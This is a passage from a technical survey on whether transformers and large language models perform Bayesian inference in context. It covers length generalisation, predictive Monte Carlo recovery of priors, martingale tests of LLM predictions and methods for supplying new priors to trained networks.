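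How much a change in length increases the error also depends on the inputs. Wu and colleagues analyse cases where test prompts, with M examples, are shorter than training prompts, with N. If the input variances fall as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, the ratio of the layer's error to ridge regression's grows as the square root of N/M. Training on prompts of 10,000 examples and testing on prompts of 100 would raise it about tenfold. If each variance is half the previous one, the ratio grows only as log N/log M, which is 2 for the same lengths.

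A similar limit affects classification. *In-context classification* (2026) studies a linear attention model whose learned coefficients do not depend on the length of the test prompt, because the architecture averages over its inputs. More examples make the average less noisy but cannot correct a coefficient that makes the model overconfident or underconfident.

### Networks that cannot count their examples

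Ordinary attention also takes averages, since its weights sum to one. Cannella, Teh and colleagues (2026) show in *Universal priors* that the output of a transformer with neither positional encodings nor masking (a restriction that lets each position draw only on earlier ones) therefore depends on the proportions of different items in the prompt but not on their number. Repeating every example ten times would leave the transformer's predictions unchanged, whereas an exact Bayesian would become more certain.

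Suppose the network matches the Bayesian predictor on training prompts of N examples. The logarithm of the posterior is, up to a constant,

log prior + N × (average log-likelihood per example).

On a test prompt of M examples, the network has the new average but still multiplies it by N. This is equivalent to raising the likelihood to the power N/M, which gives a fractional posterior. With a uniform prior on a coin's bias and training on ten tosses, such a network would respond to 60 heads in 100 tosses as it does to 6 heads in 10, predicting heads with probability 0.58, while exact Bayesian inference gives 0.60. The average is more accurate on the longer prompt, but the prior keeps the weight it had at ten tosses.

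Cannella and colleagues apply this to estimating many unknown rates from counts, such as drivers' accident rates from one year of accidents. The task is the distribution the rates come from. They prove that, with a simple training prior, the exact Bayesian predictor comes close to the best possible accuracy for every such distribution on a bounded range. On sequences longer than those in training, the fractional predictor's regret is small but remains of the order expected at the training length. This fits earlier experiments in which transformers still predicted well on longer sequences. Good predictions at new lengths are therefore compatible with the fractional rule, which differs from Bayes' rule.

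The transformers in most regression experiments do use masking, which gives them a way to count. The first item can draw only on itself, the second on two items, and so on, so the averages contain some information about position. Liu and colleagues' models without encodings must have used some information of this kind to match the Bayesian predictor at every length from 1 to 44. It is less clear whether they kept counting beyond 44. Under the priors of that experiment, a predictor whose count stopped at 44 would overstate its uncertainty at 100 examples by only about 5%. The models stayed close to the Bayesian predictor beyond 44, but this is weak evidence that they gave the prior the correct, smaller weight.

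Experiments on language models suggest that a learned count of positions can itself harm performance on long texts. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) studies a model that has no positional encodings but still fails on texts longer than its 8,000-token training window. As the model trained, small networks could read positions from its internal activity more accurately, but the model got worse at retrieving information from long texts. A related model that carried little information about position still retrieved well at 32,000 tokens. The paper attributes the decline to implicit positional overfitting, in which a network comes to depend on positions it has inferred itself.

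*Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026) likewise finds that longer training harms performance on long texts. With weight decay, language models did best after about 12,000 to 28,000 steps and then got worse. Without weight decay, they peaked at 44,000 steps, with a 55% higher score on a retrieval benchmark, but eventually got worse too. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, substantially reduced the problem. No exact Bayesian predictor is available for these texts, so the results concern only accuracy. They suggest that removing encodings does not guarantee success at new lengths.

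### Longer prompts and a fixed number of layers

Averaging over the examples hides how many there are, but it also keeps the calculation stable. The Gaussian process solver of Kang and colleagues takes one step per layer. It is certain to converge only if the step size is less than 2 divided by the sum of the noise variance and the largest eigenvalue of a matrix that compares every pair of examples. That eigenvalue typically grows in proportion to the number of examples. In a linear problem with inputs of unit variance and little noise, a step size of 1/50 works almost perfectly for 50 examples, but with more than 100 examples each step increases the error.

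Dividing the attention scores by their total compensates for this growth. Kang and colleagues prove that the solver needs such normalisation to work at new lengths. In their experiments, transformers without it failed outside the range of training lengths, while those with it remained stable.

A stable solver can still give an inexact answer. Normalisation in effect shortens each step on longer prompts, so the parts of the solution that converge slowly need more steps. A network has a fixed number of layers, and Kang and colleagues found that its solver error grew with the number of test examples. Deeper networks and a wider range of training lengths both helped. The usable range can still be wide in practice. Kang and colleagues cite a version of TabPFN that was trained on data sets of up to 2,048 examples and remained highly competitive at 10,000.

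### Efficiency on longer prompts

Error curves can make a model seem closer to the Bayesian predictor than it is, because both curves flatten as examples accumulate. In *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, Joo and Klabjan (2025) therefore divide the number of examples a transformer needs to reach a given error by the number the Bayesian predictor needs.

Their tasks are sums of sine and cosine waves with an unknown number of frequencies, similar to Panwar and colleagues' mixture but with noise. The Bayesian predictor again averages over the possible numbers of frequencies, with a ridge regression for each. The transformers had 12 layers and no positional encodings. They were trained on prompts of up to 50 examples and tested on prompts of up to 100, so half of the test lengths were longer than any in training.

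At error levels that the transformers reached after 19 examples on average, they needed at most about 10% more examples than the Bayesian predictor. At the lowest errors they reached, they needed about 45% more. Joo and Klabjan emphasise that part of this increase occurred within the range of prompt lengths used in training, but at around 50 examples the transformers still needed less than 20% more, and most of the increase came at greater lengths.

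The decline can occur without the transformer getting worse at using examples. Suppose the Bayesian's error from not knowing the task is proportional to 1/t after t examples, and the transformer's error is higher by a constant. If the transformer needs 10% more examples than the Bayesian to reach the same error at t = 19, it will need about 25% more at 50 and 50% more at 99. This is roughly the measured pattern, and it agrees with Joo and Klabjan's finding that the distance between the two sets of predictions levelled off after a few examples. Methods that use the data to select a single number of frequencies started further from the Bayesian predictor, but some kept converging towards it.

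Joo and Klabjan conclude that the inefficiency is intrinsic to in-context learning. Their theorem shows that the number of extra examples must grow in most realistic cases, but it assumes that the Bayes gap never falls below some positive level on long prompts. The theorem would not apply to a transformer whose gap shrank quickly enough. The evidence for the assumption comes from experiments. Training on 100 or 200 examples reduced the gap, as did making the network up to three times larger, but the gap did not shrink towards zero as prompts grew in either case.

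For the standard model, the gap rose sharply beyond 100 examples, twice the training length. Joo and Klabjan found that larger networks did not keep the gap moderate over a wider range of lengths, whereas Kang and colleagues found that depth helped. The two studies used different tasks, and Joo and Klabjan increased depth and width together, so their results do not isolate the effect of depth.

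## Recovering a model's prior and posterior from what it generates

Most experiments so far compare a transformer's predictions with those of a Bayesian predictor, but even a perfect match can leave the posterior undetermined. Aswadi and colleagues illustrate this with a regression that has two weights and one observed example, whose inputs are (1, 1) and output is 1. The example suggests that the weights add up to about 1 but not how they divide the total. Under a Gaussian prior, the posterior has a single peak at its mean, (0.5, 0.5). A spike-and-slab prior, which gives extra probability to weights at or close to zero, leads to a posterior that has the same mean but favours weights near (1, 0) or (0, 1).

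For new inputs of (1, −1), the output is the first weight minus the second, plus noise. Both posteriors give a mean prediction of 0, so comparing mean predictions would show no difference. But under the Gaussian prior, outputs near 0 are the most likely, while under the spike-and-slab prior, the distribution of outputs has two peaks, one on each side of 0.

Comparing whole predictive distributions solves the problem here, but not for a coin, because a single number, the posterior mean of the bias, determines the distribution of the next toss. Predictors with different priors can agree on short prompts and diverge only after more tosses, so a better test would be to examine how a model continues a sequence over many steps.

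### Predictive Monte Carlo

Aswadi and colleagues do this with predictive Monte Carlo, a method from Bayesian statistics that needs only the model's output probabilities:

1. Give the model a prompt, or an empty prompt to recover the prior.
2. Draw the next item at random from the model's predictive distribution, add it to the sequence, and repeat until the sequence is long.
3. Estimate the task from the completed sequence. For a coin, the estimate is the proportion of heads.
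4. Repeat the process many times from the same prompt.

The distribution of the estimates approximates the model's posterior after that prompt, or its prior if the prompt was empty. Given an empty prompt, the predictor for the 0.2 and 0.8 coins would generate sequences with about 20% or 80% heads, while a predictor with a uniform prior could generate sequences with any proportion of heads from 0 to 100%.

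Aswadi and colleagues first tried the method on a two-layer transformer trained on sequences of ones and zeros, with a uniform prior on the probability of a one. A uniform prior is Beta(1, 1). Each observed one adds 1 to the first parameter, and each zero adds 1 to the second. After a 32-token prompt with 5 ones and 27 zeros, the exact posterior is therefore Beta(6, 28), with mean 0.18 and standard deviation 0.064.

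The estimates came from 1,000 generated continuations of 450 tokens each and closely followed Beta(6, 28). Those from an empty prompt closely followed the uniform prior. Stopping after 450 tokens matters little here because, for an exact Bayesian, it would make the standard deviation only about 3% too small.

### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

The method relies on exchangeability, which means that reordering a sequence does not change its probability. The uniform-prior predictor has this property. For example, it gives a probability of 1/12 to both heads, heads, tails (1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4) and heads, tails, heads (1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2).

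By de Finetti's theorem, every infinite exchangeable sequence can be generated by drawing a task from some prior and then drawing each item independently from that task. So if a model's predictions define such a sequence, they are exactly the predictions of a Bayesian with some prior, even if nobody specified one. This prior need not be the training prior.

It also justifies estimating the task from generated data, because the infinite sequence determines the task. A coin's bias, for example, is the long-run proportion of heads. As *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (2024) explains, uncertainty about the task is equivalent to uncertainty about future observations. Generating those observations many times produces samples from the posterior.

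Order matters in a Markov chain, but only through which state follows which. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved a version of the theorem for sequences whose probability depends only on the first state and the number of each kind of transition, provided that every state keeps recurring. In this version, the task is the matrix of long-run transition frequencies.

A trained transformer is at best approximately exchangeable. The estimates can converge under weaker conditions, but Aswadi and colleagues did not verify any of these for their models and know of no computationally practical test. Attempts to check one such condition for TabPFN were inconclusive because they required so many simulations. The results are therefore easiest to interpret when the recovered distribution matches a known one.

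### Urns, regressions and Markov chains

Aswadi and colleagues then trained transformers on small pools of tasks and compared the recovered distributions with those of the pool-prior and continuous-prior Bayesians. The table shows where the recovered distributions matched those of the pool-prior Bayesian.

| Tasks | Pool size | Prompt | Prior | Posterior, training task | Posterior, unseen task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
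| Urns with 12 kinds of ball | 8 | 16 balls | match | match | match |
| Regressions with 8 weights | 8 | 8 examples | match | match | no match |
| Markov chains with 10 states | 4 | 8 states | match | looser match | looser match |

When the prompt came from an urn not seen in training, the transformer continued it much as if the balls had come from the training urns, as a Bayesian with the pool prior would.

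For regression, the posterior recovered from the transformer's samples on an unseen task matched neither Bayesian predictor's. Aswadi and colleagues offer two explanations and cannot tell which is right. The transformer may differ from both predictors on such prompts, or it may violate the conditions under which its samples represent a posterior.

The estimation step may also contribute to the mismatch. Least squares used all 64 examples in each completed sequence, including the 8 from the prompt. If the transformer continued the prompt exactly as a Bayesian with the pool as its prior would, 8 examples would come from the unseen task and 56 from a task in the pool, so the estimate would lie about an eighth of the way from the pool task to the unseen one. The prompt made up only 6% of the completed sequence for the urns and 2% for the Markov chains, where no mismatch appeared. Fitting only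 the generated examples would remove this effect.

The looser match for Markov chains has several possible causes. Aswadi and colleagues point out that each task has 90 free probabilities and that the network is small. Their estimator may also contribute, because it adds one imaginary transition from each state to every state, including itself. In 400 generated steps, a typical state occurs about 40 times, so the imaginary transitions pull its estimated probabilities a fifth of the way towards equality. A true probability of 0.30 would be estimated at about 0.26.

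With larger pools, the recovered posteriors moved towards those of the continuous-prior Bayesian, and the method reproduced both the task diversity threshold and transient generalisation. For the urns, this shift appeared in the posteriors but not in the predictions on 16-ball prompts. Aswadi and colleagues attribute the difference to the transformer staying closer to the pool predictor early in a sequence. Each completed sequence had 255 balls, so the recovered posterior depends mainly on the model's later predictions. A single posterior can't describe a model that behaves as though it had one prior early in a sequence and another later.

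### The martingale test

Nobody knows the training prior of a large language model, so its predictions can't be compared with an exact posterior. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, instead tested whether the predictions form a martingale, meaning that the expected future prediction equals the present one. Every Bayesian predictor for exchangeable data has this property.

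After 6 heads in 10 tosses, for example, the uniform-prior predictor gives heads a probability of 7/12. Suppose it generates the next toss itself. Heads would raise the prediction to 8/13, and tails would lower it to 7/13. The average is

7/12 × 8/13 + 5/12 × 7/13 = 7/12.

A toss that the predictor generated contains no new information about the coin, so on average it should not change the prediction. Falck and colleagues give the example of a drug company that has results for 50 of 100 patients and uses a language model to fill in the rest. If the model's predictions drift as it generates results, the company's conclusion depends on how many results the model generated and in what order.

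Falck and colleagues used coin tosses, numbers from a normal distribution, and short texts stating whether a patient had a symptom and a disease. For each prompt, they generated many continuations and checked whether the average value and the relation between one value and later ones stayed constant. They also measured whether the spread of the estimated task shrank with more data as fast as a Bayesian's would. They compared the results with those of a simulated Bayesian. With 50 observed tosses, changing the simulated Bayesian's prior made almost no difference, so a clear failure is evidence against the model being Bayesian with any reasonable prior.

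The models were Llama-2, Mistral, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. On coin tosses, most passed when the continuation was half as long as the prompt, although GPT-4 failed for two of the three biases. Failures were more frequent when the continuation was twice as long. On normally distributed numbers, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both clearly failed on the patient texts. The spread of the estimates from Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly than the Bayesian rate, while the largest GPT-3 model and Mistral came closer to it. Falck and colleagues suggest that training to follow instructions may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3 on coin tosses.

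Falck and colleagues conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning in language models is Bayesian. This conclusion holds for exact inference on exchangeable data. Approximate inference is harder to rule out, because small errors accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of departing from Bayes' rule at each step, it has a 22% chance of departing at least once in 25 steps and a 63% chance in 100. Falck and colleagues therefore relied mainly on short continuations. Predictive Monte Carlo needs long ones, and Aswadi and colleagues say it is unknown whether their method would work on language models.

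### Coin tosses and short memories

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, reached the more favourable conclusion that the models they tested broadly follow Bayes' rule and that most of the models' errors come from poor priors. They read the probabilities of heads and tails directly from open models, which is not possible with closed models such as GPT-4. Every model initially favoured heads. Models without instruction training barely changed their predictions when told that the coin was biased, but examples of tosses moved those predictions towards the right bias.

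Another part of the study casts doubt on this. Gupta and colleagues gave the models 100 tosses, with a bias of 0.75 for the first half and 0.25 for the second. They fitted a modified Bayesian update that multiplies the old counts of heads and tails by a discount factor γ before adding each new toss. For a fixed coin, Bayes' rule requires γ = 1. A lower value limits the predictor's effective memory to about 1/(1 − γ) tosses.

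| Model | Best-fitting γ | Effective memory, in tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.91 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 8 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.47 | 2 |
| OLMoE | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | 0.31 | 1.4 |

No prior for a coin with a fixed bias would produce these values, so if the bias is assumed to be fixed, the updates are wrong as well as the priors. With γ = 0.88, the prediction for a fair coin would keep fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 0.13, however many tosses the model had seen.

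Discounting older tosses would make sense if the coin could change, as it did in this test. Feder and Urbanke trained small transformers on sequences that never changed partway through, and these models kept using outdated evidence, as an exact Bayesian would. Ordinary text often changes topic, so a language model may have learned to expect change. The fits are evidence against Bayesian inference about a fixed coin, but a Bayesian whose prior allows for changes could also give recent tosses more weight.

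A discounting predictor would also pass the martingale test. Its new prediction is a weighted average of its old prediction, p, and the new toss. If it generates the toss itself, the toss comes up heads with probability p, so the expected new prediction is also p for any γ, even though the order of the tosses affects its predictions.

For the discounting predictor, predictive Monte Carlo would recover a posterior concentrated near 0 and 1, even after a prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails. Each generated toss would keep moving the prediction by about the same fraction, so a long continuation would end in almost nothing but heads or almost nothing but tails. The predictor would fail Falck and colleagues' test of whether the spread shrinks with more data.

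*BayesBench* (2026) gave models 100 coin tosses in a conversation, one per turn. As the tosses accumulated, predictions for coins with different biases moved apart, more clearly in larger models. However, smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5 and larger ones often moved too far towards 0 or 1, so scale did not reliably bring models to the Bayesian answer.

### The cost of depending on order

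Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that order dependence rules out exact Bayesian inference on exchangeable data and ask how much it adds to the loss. They prove that a model's divergence from the Bayesian, averaged over different orders, is the divergence of the model's averaged prediction plus the extra loss from using a single order. Suppose the Bayesian gives heads a probability of 0.58, while the model gives 0.53 for one order of the tosses and 0.63 for another. The model's averaged prediction matches the Bayesian's, and the dependence on order adds about 0.007 bits to the loss.

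On prompts of 256 coin tosses, two Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters had excess losses of 0.020 and 0.011 bits on the next toss. These losses are weak evidence about the models' priors, because any sensible method would predict something close to the observed frequency after so many tosses. Shorter prompts are more informative. With four tosses, the smaller model's prediction, averaged over toss orders, was 0.134 bits closer to the Bayesian prediction than to the observed frequency. But it was only 0.017 bits closer to the Bayesian prediction than to (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2), which is also a Bayesian rule, with a slightly different prior.

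The extra loss from using one arbitrary order also depends on the task. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, averaging over 16 orders of the examples reduced the smaller model's loss by 0.003 bits per question. When the prompt contained between 3 and 60 pieces of evidence for a factual question, averaging reduced the loss by about 0.15 bits per token. A model's loss can therefore be nearly Bayesian on one kind of prompt, while an arbitrary order increases it much more on another.

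Chlon and colleagues trace much of the dependence on order to positional encodings. They trained small transformers on coin tosses. The final layer of these models ignores order unless the encodings supply it. Reordering the tosses changed the predictions slightly with any of four common kinds of encoding, but had no measurable effect without encodings.

### Repeated answers

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the martingale test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B answered the same question repeatedly, with each answer added to the prompt for the next. In their main example, Llama's average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then stabilised. The drift was much smaller when the prompt began with a few answers the model had given to the question on its own. Fine-tuning the model to make its early predictions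 agree with its later ones reduced the drift further.

Stable predictions could still be inaccurate. On a set of commonsense questions, Llama was right 78% of the time when asked directly but only 50% when it answered repeatedly. Starting with five of its own direct answers brought accuracy back to 78%. Kim and colleagues emphasise that the martingale property is necessary but not sufficient for Bayesian inference. A model that ignored its earlier answers and always gave the same probabilities would also have this property.

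*Martingale Score* (2025) extends the test to written reasoning. It measures whether a model's initial belief predicts how that belief will change. A Bayesian's initial belief does not, because only new evidence should change it, and the direction of that evidence is unpredictable. If a model tends to lean further towards the answer it already favoured, its reasoning is entrenching the belief.

### Where the posterior is computed

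Predictive Monte Carlo and the martingale test use only a model's outputs, so neither can show that the model computes a posterior internally. A recovered posterior shows which beliefs would lead to the same predictions as the model's. For example, a program that only evaluates (ones + 1)/(tokens + 2) would generate continuations that recover Beta(6, 28).

Chlon and colleagues looked inside Qwen2.5-7B for the information that Bayesian prediction needs, which for a coin is the number of tosses and the number of heads. They could estimate both almost perfectly from the network's internal activity with a linear formula. Part of that accuracy is easy to achieve because the two numbers tend to grow together. The proportion of heads matters more for the prediction, and the estimates of it were less accurate (R² = 0.90, where 1 is perfect).

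To test whether the network uses this information, they copied a small part of its internal activity on one prompt into its processing of another prompt with different counts. This moved the prediction 85% to 88% of the way to the prediction for the first prompt, while random replacements had almost no effect. The network therefore appears to use count information to predict. A rule based on observed frequencies would need the same counts, so the experiment does not show that the network represents a posterior.

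Language models that reason in writing before they answer can compute a posterior explicitly in that writing. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models a series of experimental results and a prior over eight invented classes of protein. They also told the models how the proteins' hidden attributes varied within each class and how the results depended on those attributes. The models had to derive the probability of each result for each class from this information. Their posteriors were far from the exact ones when they answered without written reasoning. When newer models reasoned in writing, they reconstructed the likelihoods, applied Bayes' rule and came close to the exact posterior, with occasional arithmetic errors. In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly until it was able to run code, which it used to write a simulation that approximated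 the posterior well.

This is good evidence that language models can carry out Bayesian inference when the prompt states the prior and how the data arise. It does not show that their immediate predictions follow from a prior learned in training. Filbry and colleagues also asked for probabilities of related events, such as whether a film's rating would exceed different thresholds. Answers from separate conversations were usually inconsistent, meaning no single probability distribution could produce them all. Within one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were inconsistent in only 10% of cases. If a model's probabilities depend on the conversation, a prior recovered from one prompt may not apply to another.

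## Training a model to take on a new prior

Filbry and colleagues' language models could apply a prior described in the prompt. A transformer trained on a single distribution of tasks has no such input, and any prior it uses is fixed in its weights. Supplying the new prior at test time should restore the match with a Bayesian predictor if the transformer's predictions fail on new tasks because its prior is outdated, but not if they fail for another reason, such as inputs of unfamiliar size.

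### Full posteriors under a fixed prior

*Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference in Context?* describes transformers trained to produce samples from a full posterior, with the prior fixed by the training data. One part of the network reads a data set, and another takes a random point from a normal distribution and moves it in small steps. Training adjusts the direction of the steps until the end points follow the posterior.

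The researchers compared these samples with samples from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate standard method, or from the exact posterior where a formula exists. They trained a classifier to tell the two sets apart. It scores 0.5 if it cannot distinguish them and 1 if it always can. The table gives average scores on artificial data sets. Variational methods, the usual fast alternative, fit a simpler distribution to the posterior.

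| Statistical models | Transformer | Best variational method |
|---|---|---|
| Generalised linear models | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Factor analysis | 0.57 | 0.99 |
| Gaussian mixtures | 0.83 | 0.99 |

On 17 real data sets, the transformers again had the best average score in each group, but by smaller margins.

Agreement weakened sharply when the mean of a gamma prior on regression coefficients fell from 1 to 0.5, with the score rising from 0.62 to 0.92. Quadrupling the variance of the factor loadings raised the score from 0.55 to 0.86 in one factor analysis model, but only from 0.54 to 0.59 in another. The score can also barely change when agreement declines. When the variance of the coefficients in a linear regression quadrupled, the score rose only from 0.84 to 0.86, while the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of samples rose from 1.1 to 3.1.

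An outdated prior probably explains little of the decline in the gamma case. The exact posteriors under the old and new priors differ only by a factor proportional to e^(−β) for each coefficient β. With 50 examples, five independent inputs of unit variance and a noise variance of 0.5, this factor shifts the posterior for each coefficient by about a tenth of its standard deviation. A classifier trying to tell the two exact posteriors apart would score only about 0.56. Unless the data were much less informative than this, most of the disagreement must come from the network's approximation, which a new prior would not fix.

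Agreement also weakened as the number of coefficients increased. In one regression model, the score worsened from 0.53 with five coefficients to 0.75 with 20, while the best variational method scored 0.60 with 20.

### Prompts that begin with other tasks

*Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (Zhu, Oermann and Cho, 2026) puts information about the prior into the prompt. Each prompt begins with complete data sets from several tasks drawn from the current prior and ends with the target task.

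A prompt could start with the results of tossing 20 coins 100 times each. If half of the coins landed heads about 20 times and the rest about 80 times, the next coin probably has a bias of about 0.2 or 0.8. After 6 heads in 10 tosses of that coin, the predicted probability of heads on the next toss should be near 0.76. If the proportions of heads for the first 20 coins were instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, the prediction should be near 0.58.

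The statistical model behind this is hierarchical, meaning that it has a distribution over priors. For each prompt, a program draws a quantity λ that describes the current prior, then draws every task w from p(w | λ), and finally draws a data set from each task. The Bayesian prediction averages over both unknowns:

p(y | x, prompt) = ∫∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | target examples, λ) p(λ | prompt) dw dλ.

In the main experiments, a task has eight regression weights, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. The mean μ corresponds to λ and takes a new value between −8 and 8 in every training prompt. Each prompt contains 20 prior data sets of 50 examples each. One kind of marker precedes each prior data set, and a different kind precedes the target task. Zhu and colleagues trained a small eight-layer transformer on 10 million such prompts. The network never received μ, and the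 loss counted only its predictions for the target task.

The prior data sets contain almost everything a predictor needs to know about μ. In linear regression with this noise level, they give an estimate of μ with a standard error of about 0.08. Before seeing the first target example, an exact hierarchical Bayesian would therefore diverge from a Bayesian told the true prior by only about 0.004 bits.

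### Distance from a Bayesian told the true prior

Zhu and colleagues measured every method by its divergence from a Bayesian predictor given the true prior. In linear regression this predictor has a formula. In logistic regression, where outputs are yes or no, they approximated it with long runs of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), the family of sampling methods that includes Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Their baselines included hierarchical MCMC, which uses the correct statistical model but must infer μ from the prompt. They also included variational versions of hierarchical MCMC and of the true-prior predictor, and a transformer that received no prior data sets.

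In linear regression, the transformer with prior data sets closely matched hierarchical MCMC at every length of the target data set, as long as μ lay in the training range. The table gives the divergences for logistic regression after 20 target examples, multiplied by 1,000.

| Prior mean μ | Transformer with prior data sets | Transformer without them | Hierarchical MCMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1 | 12.6 | 2.2 |
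| 4 | 1.8 | 14.1 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 1.3 | 37.0 | 1.6 |
| 10 (outside the training range) | 3.7 | 62.7 | 5.6 |

The prior data sets clearly help. But the column without them does not show that the second transformer infers badly, because even an exact Bayesian would have to estimate μ from the 20 target examples.

A network could also misuse the extra data by pooling all the examples as if they came from one task. In the coin example, pooling would give a prediction near 0.5, because about half of all the tosses landed heads. To test for this, Zhu and colleagues kept five target examples fixed and changed the prior data sets. The transformer's predictions were much closer to those of a Bayesian predictor given the true prior than to those of one that pooled the data.

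They also checked how much the predictions depended on which data sets were drawn from the prior. The average divergence between predictions from different draws fell from 0.0074 with one prior data set to 0.0009 with 30. A hierarchical Bayesian's predictions would also depend less on the draw as the number of data sets grew, but so would those of a cruder method that averaged the data sets.

The agreement did not extend to longer prompts. A transformer trained with up to 10 prior data sets had a divergence of 0.0014 when given 10 and 0.029 when given 15, while hierarchical MCMC improved slightly. Zhu and colleagues attribute most of this increase to the prompt being longer than any used in training.

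### Priors outside the training range

At μ = 10, the transformer came closer than hierarchical MCMC to the Bayesian told the true prior. It also did better in linear regression outside the training range when the target task had few examples. Departing from exact inference therefore improved its results in these cases. A hierarchical Bayesian that gives no probability to means above 8 would estimate a mean of almost exactly 8, however strongly the prior data sets supported 10. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that the network extrapolates in the space of priors. Goddard and colleagues' transformers similarly extrapolated to new weight vectors.

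The network did not extrapolate as well to heavier tails, meaning more frequent extreme weights. Zhu and colleagues drew the weights from Student's t-distributions, whose tails get heavier as the parameter ν falls. A transformer trained only on the lightest tails, with log ν = 3, still predicted well at log ν = 1. It predicted badly at log ν = 0, where the distribution has no finite mean or variance. Hierarchical MCMC with the same restricted distribution over priors did well and badly in nearly the same cases. Training on sufficiently heavy tails brought both methods close to the Bayesian predictor given the true prior in every test.

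Zhu and colleagues take the matching failures as strong evidence that the transformer learned a mechanism consistent with hierarchical inference. But the transformer and the Bayesian predictor could fail for different reasons. At log ν = 0, the largest of the 168 weights behind a prompt usually exceeds 100, whereas weights above about 12 would have been rare in the light-tailed training. The Bayesian predictor fails because its prior rules out such heavy tails, while the transformer may fail because it can't handle numbers that large.

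In a harder experiment, they twisted a normal prior into a spiral by rotating each weight vector by an amount that depended on its length. Each prompt had a new rotation, described by 28 hidden numbers. With μ = 12, again outside the training range, the divergence was 0.262 for the transformer and 0.246 for hierarchical MCMC. The transformer took 6 milliseconds and MCMC took more than four hours. However, the two could be equally far from a third predictor and still make different predictions.

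Prior data sets can also make predictions worse. Zhu and colleagues trained transformers to predict air temperatures in Central Europe, using two prior data sets from the same area at other times. These data sets lowered the loss on new samples from −2.02 to −2.33 when training covered all of 2019, but raised it from −0.39 to 7.13 when training covered only the first half of the year and the test came from the second half. They suggest that the network relied on correlations that held only in the training months. The test dates, which are among the inputs, were also later than any in training. The network learned to use prior data sets during training, and like anything else it learned, this ability can fail when the test data differ from the training data.

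### Changing the prior of a finished network

The prior in these experiments is another hidden quantity, which an exact Bayesian infers from the sequence without changing its own distribution over priors. A new prior with μ between −8 and 8 is therefore not a distribution shift, and success on it is good in-distribution performance. The same ambiguity arose with networks trained on varied input covariances. Because Zhu and colleagues trained a new network, their results also do not show that an ordinary transformer failed only because its prior was out of date.

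A cleaner intervention would leave the network as it is and change only the prior. Yang, Rissanen and colleagues (2025), in *PriorGuide*, do this for diffusion models, which generate posterior samples by removing noise in steps. They use the relation

new posterior ∝ (new prior / training prior) × old posterior.

If the training prior over a coin's bias is uniform, 6 heads in 10 tosses give a predicted probability of heads on the next toss of 7/12, or 0.58. If the new prior is proportional to the bias b, multiplying the old posterior by b raises the prediction to 8/13, or 0.62. PriorGuide approximates this multiplication by adding a correction at each sampling step.

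In a model of radio signals with narrow new priors, the correction lowered the classifier score from 0.95 to 0.55, so the outdated prior had caused most of the error. In a model of human perception, it lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.72 for narrow priors but raised it slightly, from 0.86 to 0.88, for broad ones. The improvement for narrow priors is evidence that the network's old posterior was accurate where the new prior put its weight, but not that the network can update a prior, since the ratio comes from outside the network. The method also requires the new prior to overlap with the training prior. For example, if a network was trained on coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, no ratio could make it assign probability to a fair coin.

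### A test with a new form of prior

One of Yang and colleagues' comparisons comes close to testing whether a network has learned a general way to take on priors. The Amortized Conditioning Engine (ACE) is a transformer that receives a separate histogram of the prior for each parameter, and it was trained on priors that treated the parameters as independent. In a linear model with ten parameters, ACE's classifier score was 0.78 for narrow independent priors and 0.96 for mixtures of two clusters, which make the parameters depend on each other.

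But ACE could not have received the full new prior. If each of the ten histograms has two peaks, they are compatible with 1,024 combinations of peaks, and they don't show which two combinations are actually in the prior. Even exact inference from the histograms would therefore give wrong results.

Prior data sets avoid this problem because they can reveal any relation between the weights. Zhu and colleagues' normal priors give all eight weights the same mean and make them independent. A test could use a prior with two equally common clusters, in which the first two weights are near 3 and −3 or near −3 and 3, and the others are near 0. All these values are ordinary in training, so unfamiliar sizes could not explain a failure. Suppose ten prior data sets come from each cluster, and the first target example shows that the first weight is about 3. Different predictors would then give different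 estimates:

| Predictor | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian told the true prior | 3.0 | −3.0 |
| Hierarchical Bayesian limited to the training priors | 2.9 | 0 |
| Bayesian that ignores the prior data sets | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Bayesian that pools all the data | 0 | 0 |

An estimate near −3 for the second weight would show that the network had taken on a prior outside its training distribution. Estimates of 2.9 and 0 would instead be evidence of exact inference within a wider but still fixed training distribution. If the estimates matched none of the rows, neither explanation would fit.

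Training on this one family puts little pressure on a network to learn the first row. A fuller test would train on increasingly many forms of prior, excluding those in which one weight predicts another, and check whether the estimate moves from 0 towards −3. This would extend the task diversity experiments from tasks to priors.

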